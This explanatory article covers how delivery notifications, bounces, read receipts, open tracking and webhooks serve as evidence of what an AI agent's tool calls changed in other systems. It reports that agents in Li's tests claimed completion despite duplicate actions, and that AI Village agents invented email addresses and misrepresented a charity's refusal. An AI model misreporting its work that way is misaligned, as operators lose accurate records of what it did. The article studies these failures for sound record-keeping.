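# Delivery receipts, webhook logs and distributed tracing as evidence of what an AI agent's actions caused in other systems

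## What an agent's own record shows, and what lies beyond it

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, payment and ticketing services. Companies that run agents log these calls to find faults and so that the people responsible can say afterwards what a task changed. Their account of these changes is called a change record.

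Many effects of an agent's call occur on computers that neither the agent nor its operator can inspect. For example, a bank credits an account, a mail server files or discards a message, or a partner's software records a returned parcel as back in stock. These are downstream effects, meaning changes in another party's system, or in what a person does, that follow from the agent's action. Some of these systems send back partial evidence in the form of delivery notifications, read receipts, payment notices, timing data and the logs of webhooks (HTTP requests that one service sends to another to announce an event). Any such message or log entry is a signal, and how much it adds to a change record depends on what the agent's own log already establishes.

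### A refund in three tool calls

An online shop's support agent might settle a complaint about a lamp by refunding the customer 80 euros, emailing her a confirmation and closing her support ticket. The ticket system would then send two webhooks, one to a warehouse partner so that it expects the lamp back, and one to an outside accounting service so that it books the refund.

A language model acts on other systems by producing structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, which ordinary software turns into a request. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, defines the format of the call and the reply in *Tools* (2026). The call carries the tool's name, its arguments and an id. The reply carries the same id, the result's content and, if the tool ran into an error, an error flag. A malformed request or an unknown tool name also gets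 a reply, but with a different kind of error message. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), advised client software to set a timeout for tool calls and to log tool usage for audit. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, defines a log format that stores the call with its id, name and arguments, and the response under the same id.

At 10:01, about a minute after the agent starts work, the shop's log might look like this:

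| Time | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:04 | Refund 80 euros on payment P-311 | Refund R-52, status "pending" |
| 10:00:09 | Send the confirmation email to the customer | Message M-907, status "queued" |
| 10:00:13 | Set ticket T-18 to "closed" | Ticket T-18, status "closed" |

The webhooks are absent because the agent did not send them. The other three rows are accurate, but a hurried reader would take them to mean that the customer has her money and knows about it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers record agents' runs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate what happened in a run from what influenced an outcome and from what evidence supports it. The word "queued" came back at 10:00:09 and may well have led the agent to close the ticket, but it is poor evidence that the customer has the email.

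### Where the boundary falls

The boundary separates systems whose state the agent and its operator can read directly from those whose state they cannot. It does not always fall between companies. The shop rents its ticket system from a supplier but can look up ticket T-18 at any time, so the ticket's status is inside the boundary. The accounting service's ledger and the customer's bank account are outside it.

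One row in an agent's log can represent a long process in another system. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of booking a flight, which is one operation for the caller but, for the provider, a workflow of unknown depth over operations the caller never sees. A refund is similar. A team that builds both the agent and its tools can state how each operation behaves, but a caller using a shared interface gets only the information the interface carries.

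How people respond to an agent's actions also lies beyond its own record. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. Similarly, the lamp customer may read the confirmation and buy another lamp elsewhere. None of the shop's tools directly caused that purchase, and correcting the refund would not reverse it.

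### Effect, observation and the unknown outcome

In a variant of this case, the agent requests the refund at 10:00:04, no reply comes, and its software stops waiting after thirty seconds. The log holds a request, a time and the word "timeout". *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three possibilities that fit such an entry: the call failed before it executed, it is still running, or it finished but a later query does not yet show the result. The shop cannot tell from its log whether the payment service's database contains the refund.

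Trofimov and Novikov's model records events in the world separately from the caller's observations of them. An effect either occurred or did not, but the caller's observation of it can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown", where "unknown" describes only the caller's knowledge. In their example, a payment goes through but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the software sends the request again and pays the invoice twice. They also catalogue the errors that follow when software treats silence as success or as failure. Databases that share a recovery protocol can resolve this uncertainty between themselves, but an outside tool runs no such protocol with its caller, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool provides a way to resolve it.

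*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, requires software to distinguish "no response received" from "explicit failure received". After a timeout on an operation that changes something, the software must query the operation's status before sending it again. A change record needs the same distinction, because if an entry can only read "done" or "failed", somebody has to guess which applies when no response arrived.

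An agent can often find out whether a call took effect through a read-back, a fresh query of the target system to see whether the intended state is there. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports significantly fewer duplicate actions, in every setting tested, when software checked the external state before allowing a retry. But a read-back can mislead the agent if the request is still in flight. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) injected faults into calls to six simulated services and checked the agents' actions against a hidden ledger of what had taken effect. When a write had gone through and only the reply was missing, six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in flight, the same models checked, found nothing and sent it again, which produced a duplicate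 in 56% of episodes.

Li proves that better reasoning would not have removed that second figure altogether. Suppose a write times out at time t₀. In one case it never executes, and in another it executes after a further delay δ. A recovery policy that always completes the task in the first case within some time T must send the write again by t₀ + T. Let λ be the lag before a new effect shows up in a query. If δ is greater than T + λ, every query up to the moment of the retry returns the same answer in both cases, so the policy also sends the write again in the second case, and the original then executes too. With a known upper limit on the delay, the policy could avoid this by waiting that long, plus λ, before querying, but few services publish such a limit.

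In Li's tests, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. A closing report of "completed" is therefore weak evidence that an action happened exactly once. The services were simulated and Li chose the faults, so these percentages don't measure how often real refunds go wrong.

### What an acknowledgement can settle

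An acknowledgement is a reply saying that a request or message arrived. An old proof shows that adding more acknowledgements cannot remove all doubt. *Common knowledge revisited* credits the underlying problem to the database researcher Jim Gray, and it dates to his *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978). Two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. One general sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The other sends a confirmation, and then needs to know that the confirmation arrived before attacking.

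Sending more messengers does not help. Suppose some exchange of messages were enough, and take the shortest one. The general who sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if that message is lost, so the message is unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses traced the difficulty to common knowledge, in which both parties know a fact, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A coordinated attack requires common knowledge, which unreliable messengers cannot produce. If neither general attacks when no messages arrive, then under any correct protocol they never attack.

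The result only rules out both sides becoming certain together. When the reply "R-52, pending" arrives, the shop knows that the payment service received the request and created a refund, but the service has no assurance that the shop got the reply. The problem affects the shop when the reply goes missing, and an extra round of confirmations doesn't solve it, because the doubt only moves to whichever message comes last.

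Even an acknowledgement that arrives safely can cover only information available to its sender. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned a small packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the target machine. Applications found little use for this packet because they needed confirmation that the machine had acted on the message, and a great deal could go wrong between delivery and action. Only the target application can send that confirmation, which Saltzer and colleagues word as "I did it" or "I didn't". They call the general principle the end-to-end argument: some functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends, however reliable the network in between.

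"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at M.I.T. in which a chain of gateways verified a checksum on every hop, so programmers assumed that files arrived intact. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no checksum applied. Every hop passed its check, but some of an operating system's source files were still corrupted. A file transfer program would have caught the damage if it had read the finished copy back from the far disk and compared it with the original.

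Saltzer and colleagues make an exception for a receiving machine that, on accepting a message, also takes responsibility for seeing that the application acts on it. For some purposes, that machine's acceptance is enough. A service's "accepted" reply looks the same whether or not the service has taken on that responsibility. In the shop's log, the reply for ticket T-18 is close to an "I did it", since the request was only to close the ticket. The refund reply confirms that a process has begun, and the mail service's "queued" means roughly that the service will try to send the message.

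### Identifiers that survive a retry

Since the caller often cannot find out what happened to a request, engineers make it safe to send the request again. The caller attaches a value called an idempotency key, and the service carries out the operation at most once for that key, however many copies arrive, and answers repeats with the original result. Li shows that if a service works this way, resending with the same key until a reply comes produces exactly one effect, whether the original request was lost, completed or still in progress. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. It returns the original charge when a key is repeated with the same parameters and rejects the request if the parameters differ.

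In the contract Liu and colleagues simulated, a key prevents a duplicate only if the retry repeats the same operation and payload within 24 hours, the period for which the service stores keys. Adding a key only on the retry does not prevent a duplicate of an original request sent without one. Li's results support this. None of the 432 retries of in-flight requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 such retries whose first attempt had no key.

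Models also sometimes mishandle keys. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key alongside an irrelevant one. When the prompt labeled the irrelevant key "Candidate recovery key", the model used the valid one in 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two sibling models got all 40 right under every label. It seems safer to have the software around the model attach the key. However, many tools offer no key to attach, and the standard annotations in the Model Context Protocol do not provide one. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a tool's maker can mark the tool as safe to repeat, but the mark supplies no key and nothing enforces it.

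A correlation identifier is any value that someone can use to match a signal to the action that caused it. R-52, M-907 and T-18 all qualify. For example, the shop can match a bounce message that quotes M-907 to the second row of the log. But the services issued those identifiers and sent them in their replies, so after a timeout the shop has no R-52 to search for. It has only values that it chose before sending the request, such as an idempotency key or its own order number. This is why *OpenAgenet* has the caller query with the original request identifier, and why a shop that wants to trace its refunds should put its own identifier in every request that has room for one.

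### The ladder of claims

"The customer was notified" can mean several things, and people who disagree about whether it is true often have different ones in mind. Five claims of increasing strength cover most cases:

| Claim | Confirmation email | Refund | Webhook to the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request accepted | The mail service takes the agent's request | The payment service creates the refund | The ticket system queues the notice |
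| Message handed over | The customer's mail server takes the message | The customer's bank takes the refund instruction | The warehouse's server takes the HTTP request |
| Delivered | The message is in her mailbox | The 80 euros are in her account | The notice is in the warehouse's own database |
| Displayed | Her mail program shows the message | Her bank statement shows the credit | A screen in the warehouse shows the expected return |
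| Acted on | She stops chasing the shop | She spends the money or drops her complaint | Staff take the lamp back into stock |

Each rung needs its own evidence, usually from a different party. Evidence for a low rung never establishes a higher one, but evidence for a high rung usually establishes those below it. If the customer answers the confirmation email, for example, no delivery notification is needed to show that it arrived. Software can also skip a rung, as when the accounting service books the refund without showing it to anyone.

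At 10:01 the shop's log reaches the lowest rung for the email and the refund. For the webhooks it does not reach even that, because the reply about T-18 covers the ticket and not the notices. Among the things the log cannot contain are:

- whether the customer's mail server took the message, refused it or filed it as spam, and whether she has seen it;
- whether the 80 euros will reach her account, or the refund will fail some days from now;
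- whether the ticket system sent its two webhooks, and what the warehouse and the accounting service replied;
- whether the accounting service booked the refund once, twice or not at all;
- what the customer and the warehouse staff did as a result.

Some of these facts do not exist yet at 10:01, and the shop can learn them later if somebody reports them. Others may already exist in another company's records, but they won't reach the agent's log unless a signal comes back or the shop asks for them. If the agent's software had left a fourth call out of the log, only a party outside the software's control with its own record of the same actions could reveal the gap.

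## Email delivery notifications and bounces

When the mail service replied "queued" at 10:00:09, it had not yet contacted the customer's mail server. The message travels the rest of the way over SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), which mail servers use to pass messages to one another. SMTP requires servers to report failures, in notices called bounces, and an optional extension lets a sender request reports of success as well. The standard format for both is the delivery status notification (DSN), a machine-readable report from a mail server on what happened to a message.

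### How a message changes hands

The shop has the customer's address as customer@postbox.example. The mail service's server looks up postbox.example in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, to find the servers that accept mail for that domain. It connects to one of them and sends the envelope, which contains a return address for error reports (the MAIL command) and the recipient's address (the RCPT command). It then sends the message itself, with the headers and text that the customer will see. The receiving server answers each step with a numeric code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s a temporary problem and those in the 500s a permanent one.

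The most important reply is the one the receiving server sends after the end of the message. Klensin (2008), *SMTP*, the standard in force, describes a success code at that point as a formal handoff of responsibility. The receiving server takes over the sending server's duty to pass the message on or report that it could not, and it must not lose the message for a "frivolous" reason such as a later crash. Klensin (2025), *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, a draft meant to replace that standard, keeps the rule. SMTP therefore fits the exception that Saltzer and colleagues allowed, in which a machine's acceptance of a message is useful because the machine also accepts responsibility for it.

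The receiving server may relay the message to another server. It then becomes the sending server for the next hop, and the same exchange takes place again. The shop's message takes two hops because the customer has set her Postbox account to forward everything to a newer account at newmail.example. The shop doesn't know about the newer account.

| Step | Reply | Who must now deliver the message or report failure |
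|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the mail service | "queued" | The mail service |
| The mail service offers the message to Postbox, which refuses the address | 550 | Still the mail service |
| The mail service offers the message to Postbox, which accepts it | 250 | Postbox |
| Postbox forwards the message to Newmail, which accepts it | 250 | Newmail |

Which company writes the bounce therefore depends on when the delivery fails. In the second row, Postbox refuses the message during the connection, and the mail service writes the bounce based on the code it received from Postbox. If Postbox accepts the message and then finds that it cannot store it, Postbox writes the bounce.

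Bounces go to the return address on the envelope, which may differ from the "From" address that the customer sees. If the shop uses a mail-sending service, the return address is often a mailbox that the service runs, so the shop learns of a bounce only if the service passes it on. The bounce itself has an empty return address, so a failed bounce cannot trigger another. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, notes that a server doesn't have to report failure when the return address is empty. An agent that sent ordinary mail with an empty return address would therefore get no bounces.

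### Asking for a notification

Servers normally report failures and sometimes long delays, but not successes. Moore (2003), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Service Extension for Delivery Status Notifications (DSNs)*, defines an extension with which a sender can change this. It adds two parameters to each of the envelope commands. For the lamp customer's confirmation, the commands might look like this:

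```
MAIL FROM:<bounces@shop.example> RET=HDRS ENVID=refund-mail-T18
RCPT TO:<customer@postbox.example> NOTIFY=SUCCESS,FAILURE,DELAY
     ORCPT=rfc822;customer@postbox.example
```

NOTIFY lists the events the sender wants to be notified of, or takes the value NEVER to request no notices. ORCPT preserves the address as the sender wrote it, in case a later server redirects the message. RET controls whether a failure notice should return the whole message (FULL) or only its headers (HDRS).

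ENVID, the envelope identifier, is a label the sender chooses, and it comes back in every DSN about this transmission. Mail servers do not interpret it. It can be up to 100 characters long, although Moore advises mail programs to keep it to 38. The shop can choose it before sending the message, which makes it the email counterpart of the order number or idempotency key that a shop can attach to a refund. Whether the shop can set it in practice depends on its mail service, which writes the envelope.

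A request for notices travels only as far as the servers that support it. A supporting server lists "DSN" among the extensions it announces when another server connects, and it must pass all four parameters unchanged to the next server if that server also supports the extension. If the next server does not support it and the sender asked to be notified of success, the last supporting server sends back a notice that it relayed the message, and the sender may receive no further notice.

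### Inside a notification

*An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications* (Moore and Vaudreuil, 2003) defines the format of a delivery status notification (DSN). A DSN is an email with up to three parts. The first explains the outcome in ordinary language for people, the second gives it as labelled fields for software, and the third returns some or all of the original message. The fields about the message as a whole come first, followed by a group for each recipient.

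If Postbox supports the extension, it might send the shop the following fields, modelled on a sample notice that Moore provides:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting-MTA | dns; mx.postbox.example | The mail server that attempted the delivery. "MTA" stands for message transfer agent, and "dns" means that an internet domain name follows |
| Original-Envelope-ID | refund-mail-T18 | The shop's own label, copied from ENVID |
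| Original-Recipient | rfc822; customer@postbox.example | The address the shop wrote, copied from ORCPT. "rfc822" marks an ordinary internet address |
| Final-Recipient | rfc822; customer@postbox.example | The address on the envelope when the reporting server accepted the message |
| Action | delivered | What the reporting server did with the message |
| Status | 2.0.0 | A code for the result, here success with no further detail |

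Of these fields, only Reporting-MTA, Final-Recipient, Action and Status are compulsory. A server that sends only these will leave out the shop's label, so the shop must match the notice to its log by the recipient's address and whatever part of the message the server returned. Neither is reliable. Moore and Vaudreuil warn that forwarding can turn the final address into "a totally unrecognizable mess", and Bernstein notes that some mail servers never return a copy of the message.

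An email's header usually also contains a Message-ID, which identifies the content of the message rather than a particular sending of it, as the envelope identifier does. If an agent resends a confirmation after a timeout, both copies may have the same Message-ID. Separate envelope identifiers would let the shop see that the first copy arrived and the second bounced.

Failure notices can include more detail. The Diagnostic-Code field holds the original error code. If the optional Remote-MTA field is present, that code came from the next server along rather than the one writing the report, so the shop can tell whether Postbox refused the address or the mail service gave up. Another optional field, Final-Log-ID, identifies an entry in the final server's log. The shop cannot read that log, but in a dispute it could give the reference to somebody who can.

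### Which outcomes are final

The Action field can take five values:

| Action | What happened | Can the outcome still change? |
|---|---|---|
| failed | The reporting server has given up on this recipient | No further notice should follow |
| delayed | The server has not got the message through but is still trying | Yes, to success or failure |
| delivered | The message reached the address the sender specified | No further notice should follow |
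| relayed | The message went to a system that will not confirm delivery | Yes, a failure notice may follow |
| expanded | The message reached the address, and the server forwarded it to several others | Yes, notices of delay or failure may follow |

"Failed" and "delivered" are thus the only final values, and a sender should receive at most one of them for each address it wrote to. A final value means that the reporting server has finished its work, but the report can still be wrong about the customer, as later examples show.

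Software that reads only the Action field or only the Status field will make mistakes, even though the two seem to overlap. Status codes have three parts. The first is 2 for success, 4 for a temporary failure that has persisted, or 5 for a permanent failure. The second gives the likely source of the problem, and the third gives the exact error if the server can identify it. Moore and Vaudreuil reproduce a real bounce from July 1994, in which a server had tried for five days to reach another that never answered. Its Action was "failed" because the server had stopped trying, but its Status was 4.0.0 because the cause was in principle temporary. A program that took every code beginning with 4 to mean "still trying" would have kept waiting for the delivery of a message that the server was about to delete from its queue.

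A temporary fault may produce a permanent-failure code, so Moore and Vaudreuil recommend that mailing lists remove a subscriber only if bounces persist. An agent with permission to edit customer records needs to follow the same rule, or a brief fault at Postbox could lead it to delete a good address.

In another of their samples, from a British academic network, a server sent a delay notice after 24 hours and was due to keep trying for seven days. The shop's agent finished its task in about a minute, so the waiting period, the time during which a later signal can still reverse an earlier one, can run for days after the agent has stopped. Another part of the shop's software therefore has to receive the bounce and attach it to the entry for M-907.

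### What "delivered" leaves open

For an ordinary address, Moore defines delivery as placing the message in the recipient's mailbox. If the recipient collects mail through a separate program, as most people do, the message is delivered when it becomes available to that program, even if the program never fetches it. This is the third rung of the ladder, "delivered", and it doesn't show whether anyone read the message. The definition also doesn't distinguish between an inbox and a spam folder.

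Some addresses have no mailbox behind them. The warehouse partner might use returns@warehouse.example as a mailing list that forwards mail to six members of staff. Delivery is then complete when the list software receives the message, even if it refuses to distribute it. The list may send a rejection afterwards, possibly as an ordinary email that a program looking for DSNs would miss. If the list does distribute the message, it changes the return address to its administrator's, so any bounces from the six mailboxes go to the administrator.

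Aliases also forward mail to other addresses, but they leave the return address unchanged. An alias that points to one address should normally pass on the sender's request for notices and send none of its own, so the "delivered" notice comes from the real destination. If an alias points to several addresses, the server can report "relayed" and drop the request, pass the request to exactly one address, or report "expanded" and ask the destinations to report only problems. If the server passes the request to one address, a sender who receives a single "delivered" notice cannot tell that there were other recipients.

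The lamp customer's forwarding could work in two ways, one of which is open, meaning the sender can learn the forwarding address. In Moore's example of open forwarding, mail for an address called George is forwarded to an address called Sam at a different organisation, but Sam's mailbox is full. After trying for several days, Sam's server sends the original sender a bounce that lists George as the original recipient and Sam as the final one. The sender learns that delivery failed, and also where George's mail goes.

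To keep a forwarding address confidential, a server may treat it like a mailing list. It reports "delivered" for the address the sender knows, then sends the message onward with a new return address. Suppose Postbox does this. At 10:00:41 the shop receives a notice with the Action "delivered" and the shop's own label, refund-mail-T18. Newmail accepts the forwarded copy, finds that the customer's account is full and, a few days later, sends a bounce to Postbox, so the shop never sees it. The customer still has no confirmation, even though every notice was correct under the standard.

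Moore and Vaudreuil list several other ways to protect the address. The forwarding server can report "relayed", which at least alerts the sender that it can't trace the message any further. The server can also become the sender of the forwarded copy, wait for the final result and then send the original sender its own notice. Then "delivered" would mean that the message had reached the Newmail account. The shop cannot distinguish that notice from the one it received at 10:00:41. A careful entry in its change record would be "Postbox reported delivery to customer@postbox.example", with no claim about the customer herself.

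### Bounces for messages that arrived, and forged notices

A lost acknowledgement can also make a failure notice wrong, even when no server gives a deliberately false response. Suppose the mail service transmits the whole confirmation and Postbox puts it in the customer's mailbox, but the connection drops before the success code gets back. The mail service has no record that Postbox accepted the message, so it sends it again. If the second attempt fails, perhaps because the mailbox has since filled up, the mail service issues a "failed" notice even though the customer has the first copy.

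Moore and Vaudreuil describe this race and conclude that a recipient may have received a message even when the sender gets a "failed" notice. More often, presumably, the second attempt also succeeds and the customer gets two copies. To narrow the gap, Klensin requires receiving servers to answer as quickly as possible once a message ends. No protocol can close it completely, because whichever side sends the last message cannot be sure it arrived, as in the two generals problem.

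The error is harmless if the shop just sends the confirmation again. It would matter more if the email had contained an offer or a cancellation and, after seeing a bounce, the agent acted as though the recipient did not know about it.

Moore and Vaudreuil state that a DSN is as easy to forge as any other email. They list false reports of delivery, failure and relaying, false recipients or remote servers, and notices about mail that nobody sent. A false report of failure could be more dangerous for an agent than a false report of delivery. After reading that customer@postbox.example no longer works, a support agent might accept a "new" address from a follow-up message and send the refund details to a stranger.

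An unpredictable envelope identifier offers some protection, because a forger who never saw the original envelope cannot copy it. It won't stop someone who runs one of the servers on the route. Klensin holds that only end-to-end methods, such as digital signatures, can really secure mail, because measures between servers generally authenticate one server to the next and not the whole chain. The shop's software can at least refuse to change anything because of a notice whose identifier matches no message in its log.

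### How often senders get a success notice

An email extension dating from the 1990s lets senders ask for success notices. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, a draft from the body that maintains the internet's technical standards, call such requests useful but report that they "have not been widely implemented and deployed". Their draft requires mail servers to support encrypted connections and recommends support for some other extensions, but for notification requests it only advises senders to be ready for servers that don't recognise them. It does recommend that mail systems support the standard format for notices. A sender can therefore expect to receive many failure notices in that format, but should not count on a "delivered" notice for every success.

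Not every server supports the extension, so the shop cannot assume that all its customers' servers do. The mail service can check each time it connects, because a server that supports the extension lists it. If Postbox does not list it, the best notice available is "relayed", which would mean only that Postbox accepted the message.

Mail-sending services fill this gap with their own events, which customers such as the shop can view on a dashboard or receive by webhook. Amazon SES and SendGrid, two large services, both report a delivery once the recipient's mail server has accepted the message. As the sending side of the SMTP connection, the service usually has no better evidence than that server's success code. This is the second rung on the ladder of claims, "message handed over", whereas a DSN with the Action "delivered" is evidence for the third. The word "delivered" in the shop's log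 could therefore mean either, depending on its source, and a change record that stores only the word would lose the difference.

A service's "delivered" event can therefore be followed by a bounce, whereas a "delivered" DSN is meant to be final. Postbox can accept the confirmation at 10:00:12, fail to store it an hour later, and send a bounce. The shop would then have a delivery event and a bounce for the same message, both accurate. The bounce should determine the entry's current status, but the record should keep both, because the delivery event explains why the agent or a colleague believed at 10:30 that the customer had the email.

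### Mail that disappears without a bounce

The duty to deliver or report has exceptions, mostly because of spam. Klensin accepts that a server may in practice drop a message without telling the sender, but he calls this extremely dangerous and would limit it to mail that is almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. For mail with hostile content, he says servers should normally send no bounce, because the return address is probably false and the notice would go to an innocent third party. Both decisions depend on a filter's judgement, and a filter could misjudge a refund confirmation because, like many fraudulent emails, it contains an amount of money and perhaps a link.

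Bounces can also get lost. A bounce has an empty return address, so if it can't be delivered, the server handling it doesn't send another. Moore describes a message whose recipient and return addresses are both bad. The message disappears without anyone knowing unless a server alerts its local administrator, as he recommends. A shop that mistypes its return address when setting up its mail won't see bounces from servers that accept its messages, so its record will show unusually few failures.

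Even if only 1% of messages were lost without a bounce, a shop that sends 10,000 confirmations a month would lose 100 of them. The absence of a bounce is some evidence that a message arrived, but it is weaker evidence than a notice confirming delivery.

### When an agent makes up the address

Emails from AI agents can also fail because a language model can invent a plausible address, which human senders do less often. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a case from the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents with their own computers and internet access pursue open-ended goals. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote a benefits screening tool and a puzzle game. The models had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen of the emails reached a person.

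A change record built from the agents' tool calls could have listed some 300 emails sent. Any other signals would depend on how each address was wrong. If the domain does not exist, the sending server's lookup fails and the server must report an error. If the domain exists but the mailbox doesn't, the receiving server should refuse the address or send a bounce later. In both cases, a bounce may be the first sign in the sender's systems that the agent made up the address. A cluster of bounces from one task is a reason to check everything else the agent wrote.

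An email address that the agent invented may belong to someone else, and some domains accept mail for any name. In either case the sender gets no bounce, and might even get a valid "delivered" notice for a message that went to the wrong person. No field in a delivery status notification (DSN) shows this error, since the Original-Recipient field only repeats the address that the agent supplied. The sender has to compare that address with the one in its own customer record, which software can do before the message is sent.

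A reply from a person is stronger evidence that an email arrived than any delivery notice, but only if the record keeps the reply itself. One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and declined both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 later wrote in emails that Heifer was deploying it around the world. The original replies would have confirmed that two emails had arrived and that the charity had declined, while the agents' own summaries would have supported only the first conclusion. For the same reason, the shop should store each bounce or notice in its original form, next to whatever the agent wrote about it.

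## Read receipts and open tracking

Delivery notifications show at most that the confirmation email reached the customer's mailbox. The next stage, "displayed", needs evidence from her mail program. The shop can ask that program for a read receipt, which she may refuse. It can also have its mail service hide a tracking image in the email and log when the program loads it, without asking her.

### How a sender requests a receipt

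Hansen and Melnikov (2017), in *Message Disposition Notification*, define the standard read receipt, whose formal name is message disposition notification (MDN). The sender requests one with a line in the message's header:

```
Message-ID: <refund-t18@shop.example>
Disposition-Notification-To: support@shop.example
```

A request for a read receipt travels inside the message, unlike a request for a delivery notification, so only the recipient's mail program acts on it. The program can ignore the request without telling the sender. Hansen and Melnikov strongly recommend that the program get the user's consent before sending a receipt, either for each message or through a general setting, and they want it to send nothing by default.

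One of their rules says that if the address for receipts differs from the return address on the envelope, the program must not send a receipt until the user confirms it. This makes it harder for an attacker to flood a stranger's mailbox with receipts, but it would also affect many automated senders. The shop's envelope has the return address bounces@shop.example, so even a customer whose program normally answers every request would have to approve this one. The shop could avoid the need for approval by having receipts sent to its bounce mailbox.

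If the customer agrees, her program might send back these fields, modelled on Hansen and Melnikov's sample:

```
Reporting-UA: Foomail 97.1
Original-Recipient: rfc822;customer@postbox.example
Final-Recipient: rfc822;customer@newmail.example
Original-Message-ID: <refund-t18@shop.example>
Disposition: manual-action/MDN-sent-manually; displayed
```

The shop can match the receipt to its log by the Message-ID. The receipt has no field for the envelope identifier, so it can't show which of two copies with the same Message-ID the customer opened. This receipt also reveals her forwarding address at Newmail, though the standard lets her program put the Postbox address in the Final-Recipient field instead.

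### What "displayed" means

The last word of the Disposition field can take four values:

| Value | What happened to the message | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| displayed | The program showed it to someone reading the mailbox | Whether that person read or understood it, and whether it was the customer |
| dispatched | The program sent it somewhere, for example to a printer or another address | Whether anyone has seen it |
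| processed | Rules or a server handled it without showing it to the user | Whether a person uses the mailbox at all |
| deleted | The user or the software deleted it | Whether anyone saw it first, or will restore it and read it later |

The rest of the field describes what triggered the action and how the receipt came to be sent. "Manual-action" means the user gave an explicit instruction, such as opening the message, and "automatic-action" means software acted without one. "MDN-sent-manually" means the user approved this particular receipt, and "MDN-sent-automatically" means an earlier setting allowed it.

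These values are an unreliable way to tell people from software. They reveal how the user has configured her program, so Hansen and Melnikov allow the program to protect her privacy by putting the two manual values in every receipt. A change record that treated "manual-action" as proof of a human reader would sometimes be wrong.

A mail program sends at most one receipt for each recipient. If the customer's program reports that she deleted the confirmation unread, and she restores and reads it the next day, the shop will get no correction. Two programs that open the same mailbox can each send a receipt unless they coordinate, so the shop might get a "deleted" receipt from her phone and a "displayed" receipt from her laptop.

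A missing receipt is even weaker evidence. The customer may have refused to send one, her program may not support receipts, the receipt may have been lost, or she may never have opened the email. The shop's log looks the same in every case. Hansen and Melnikov state that receipts cannot guarantee that a recipient did or did not see a message. Receipts are also as easy to forge as delivery notifications, and according to the standard, people do forge them.

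### How open and click tracking works

Mail-sending services offer another method, which doesn't depend on the recipient's agreement. For the shop's message M-907 it would work as follows:

1. Before sending the email, the mail service adds a tiny, invisible image to it. The image file stays on the service's own server, at an address that the service uses for this message only.
2. When a mail program displays the email, it requests the image from that address.
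3. The server logs the request. According to SendGrid's *Understanding Apple Mail Privacy Protection and Open Events*, the data include the time, the browser or mail program, and an approximate location based on the network (IP) address.
4. The service matches the image's address to M-907 and reports an "open" event to the shop.

Click tracking is similar. The service replaces each link in the email with a unique link to its own server, which logs a "click" and then redirects the browser to the intended page.

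The unique address identifies a copy of the message, not the person looking at it. *Robust identification of email tracking* (2018) explains that the server logs every access separately, so it can follow one email across several devices. If the customer forwards the confirmation to her brother and he opens it, the shop sees another open under her name.

The server receives only a request for an image file. Calling that request an "open" assumes that a program requests the image when, and only when, somebody displays the email.

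### Images that load before anyone opens the email

Apple's Mail Privacy Protection deliberately breaks that assumption. According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*, the Mail app by default downloads images in the background, whether or not the user engages with the email. It sends the requests through two relays, so that no single operator knows both the user's IP address and what she received. An "open" from such an account still suggests to the shop that the message reached her mailbox, so it is evidence for the third rung, "delivered", but not for the fourth.

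The shop cannot discount every Apple open either. In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Cardwell describes repeated tests on two iPhones in which the app loaded no images until he opened the email, even hours later, and then loaded them all at once. He suggests that his type of mail account or his country might explain the difference. beehiiv's *Declining open rates* also reports that Apple began changing the timing of its downloads in April 2024. An Apple open may therefore mean that a person opened the message or that a phone received it.

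Gmail also loads some images in advance when the user has an active session. Bird's *Update on the Gmail App Prefetching Images* reports that between 1% and 6% of the 9.8 billion Gmail opens it analyzed were false. Software can filter out these false opens because the requests carry a distinctive program name.

More recently, recorded Gmail opens have fallen without a matching change in how people use their mail. Validity's *What's Really Behind Gmail's Open Rate Drop* reports that image loading fell by about a third in late November 2025. The newsletter platform Substack investigated low open rates from 27 March to 11 May 2026 and traced them to a change in how Gmail handles tracking images, according to Pingoru's *Substack incident* (2026). Badsender (2026), an email agency, followed three campaigns by one client. Recorded Gmail opens fell by more than half between 27 April and 13 May while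 clicks rose, then almost recovered by 18 May, although the client had changed nothing.

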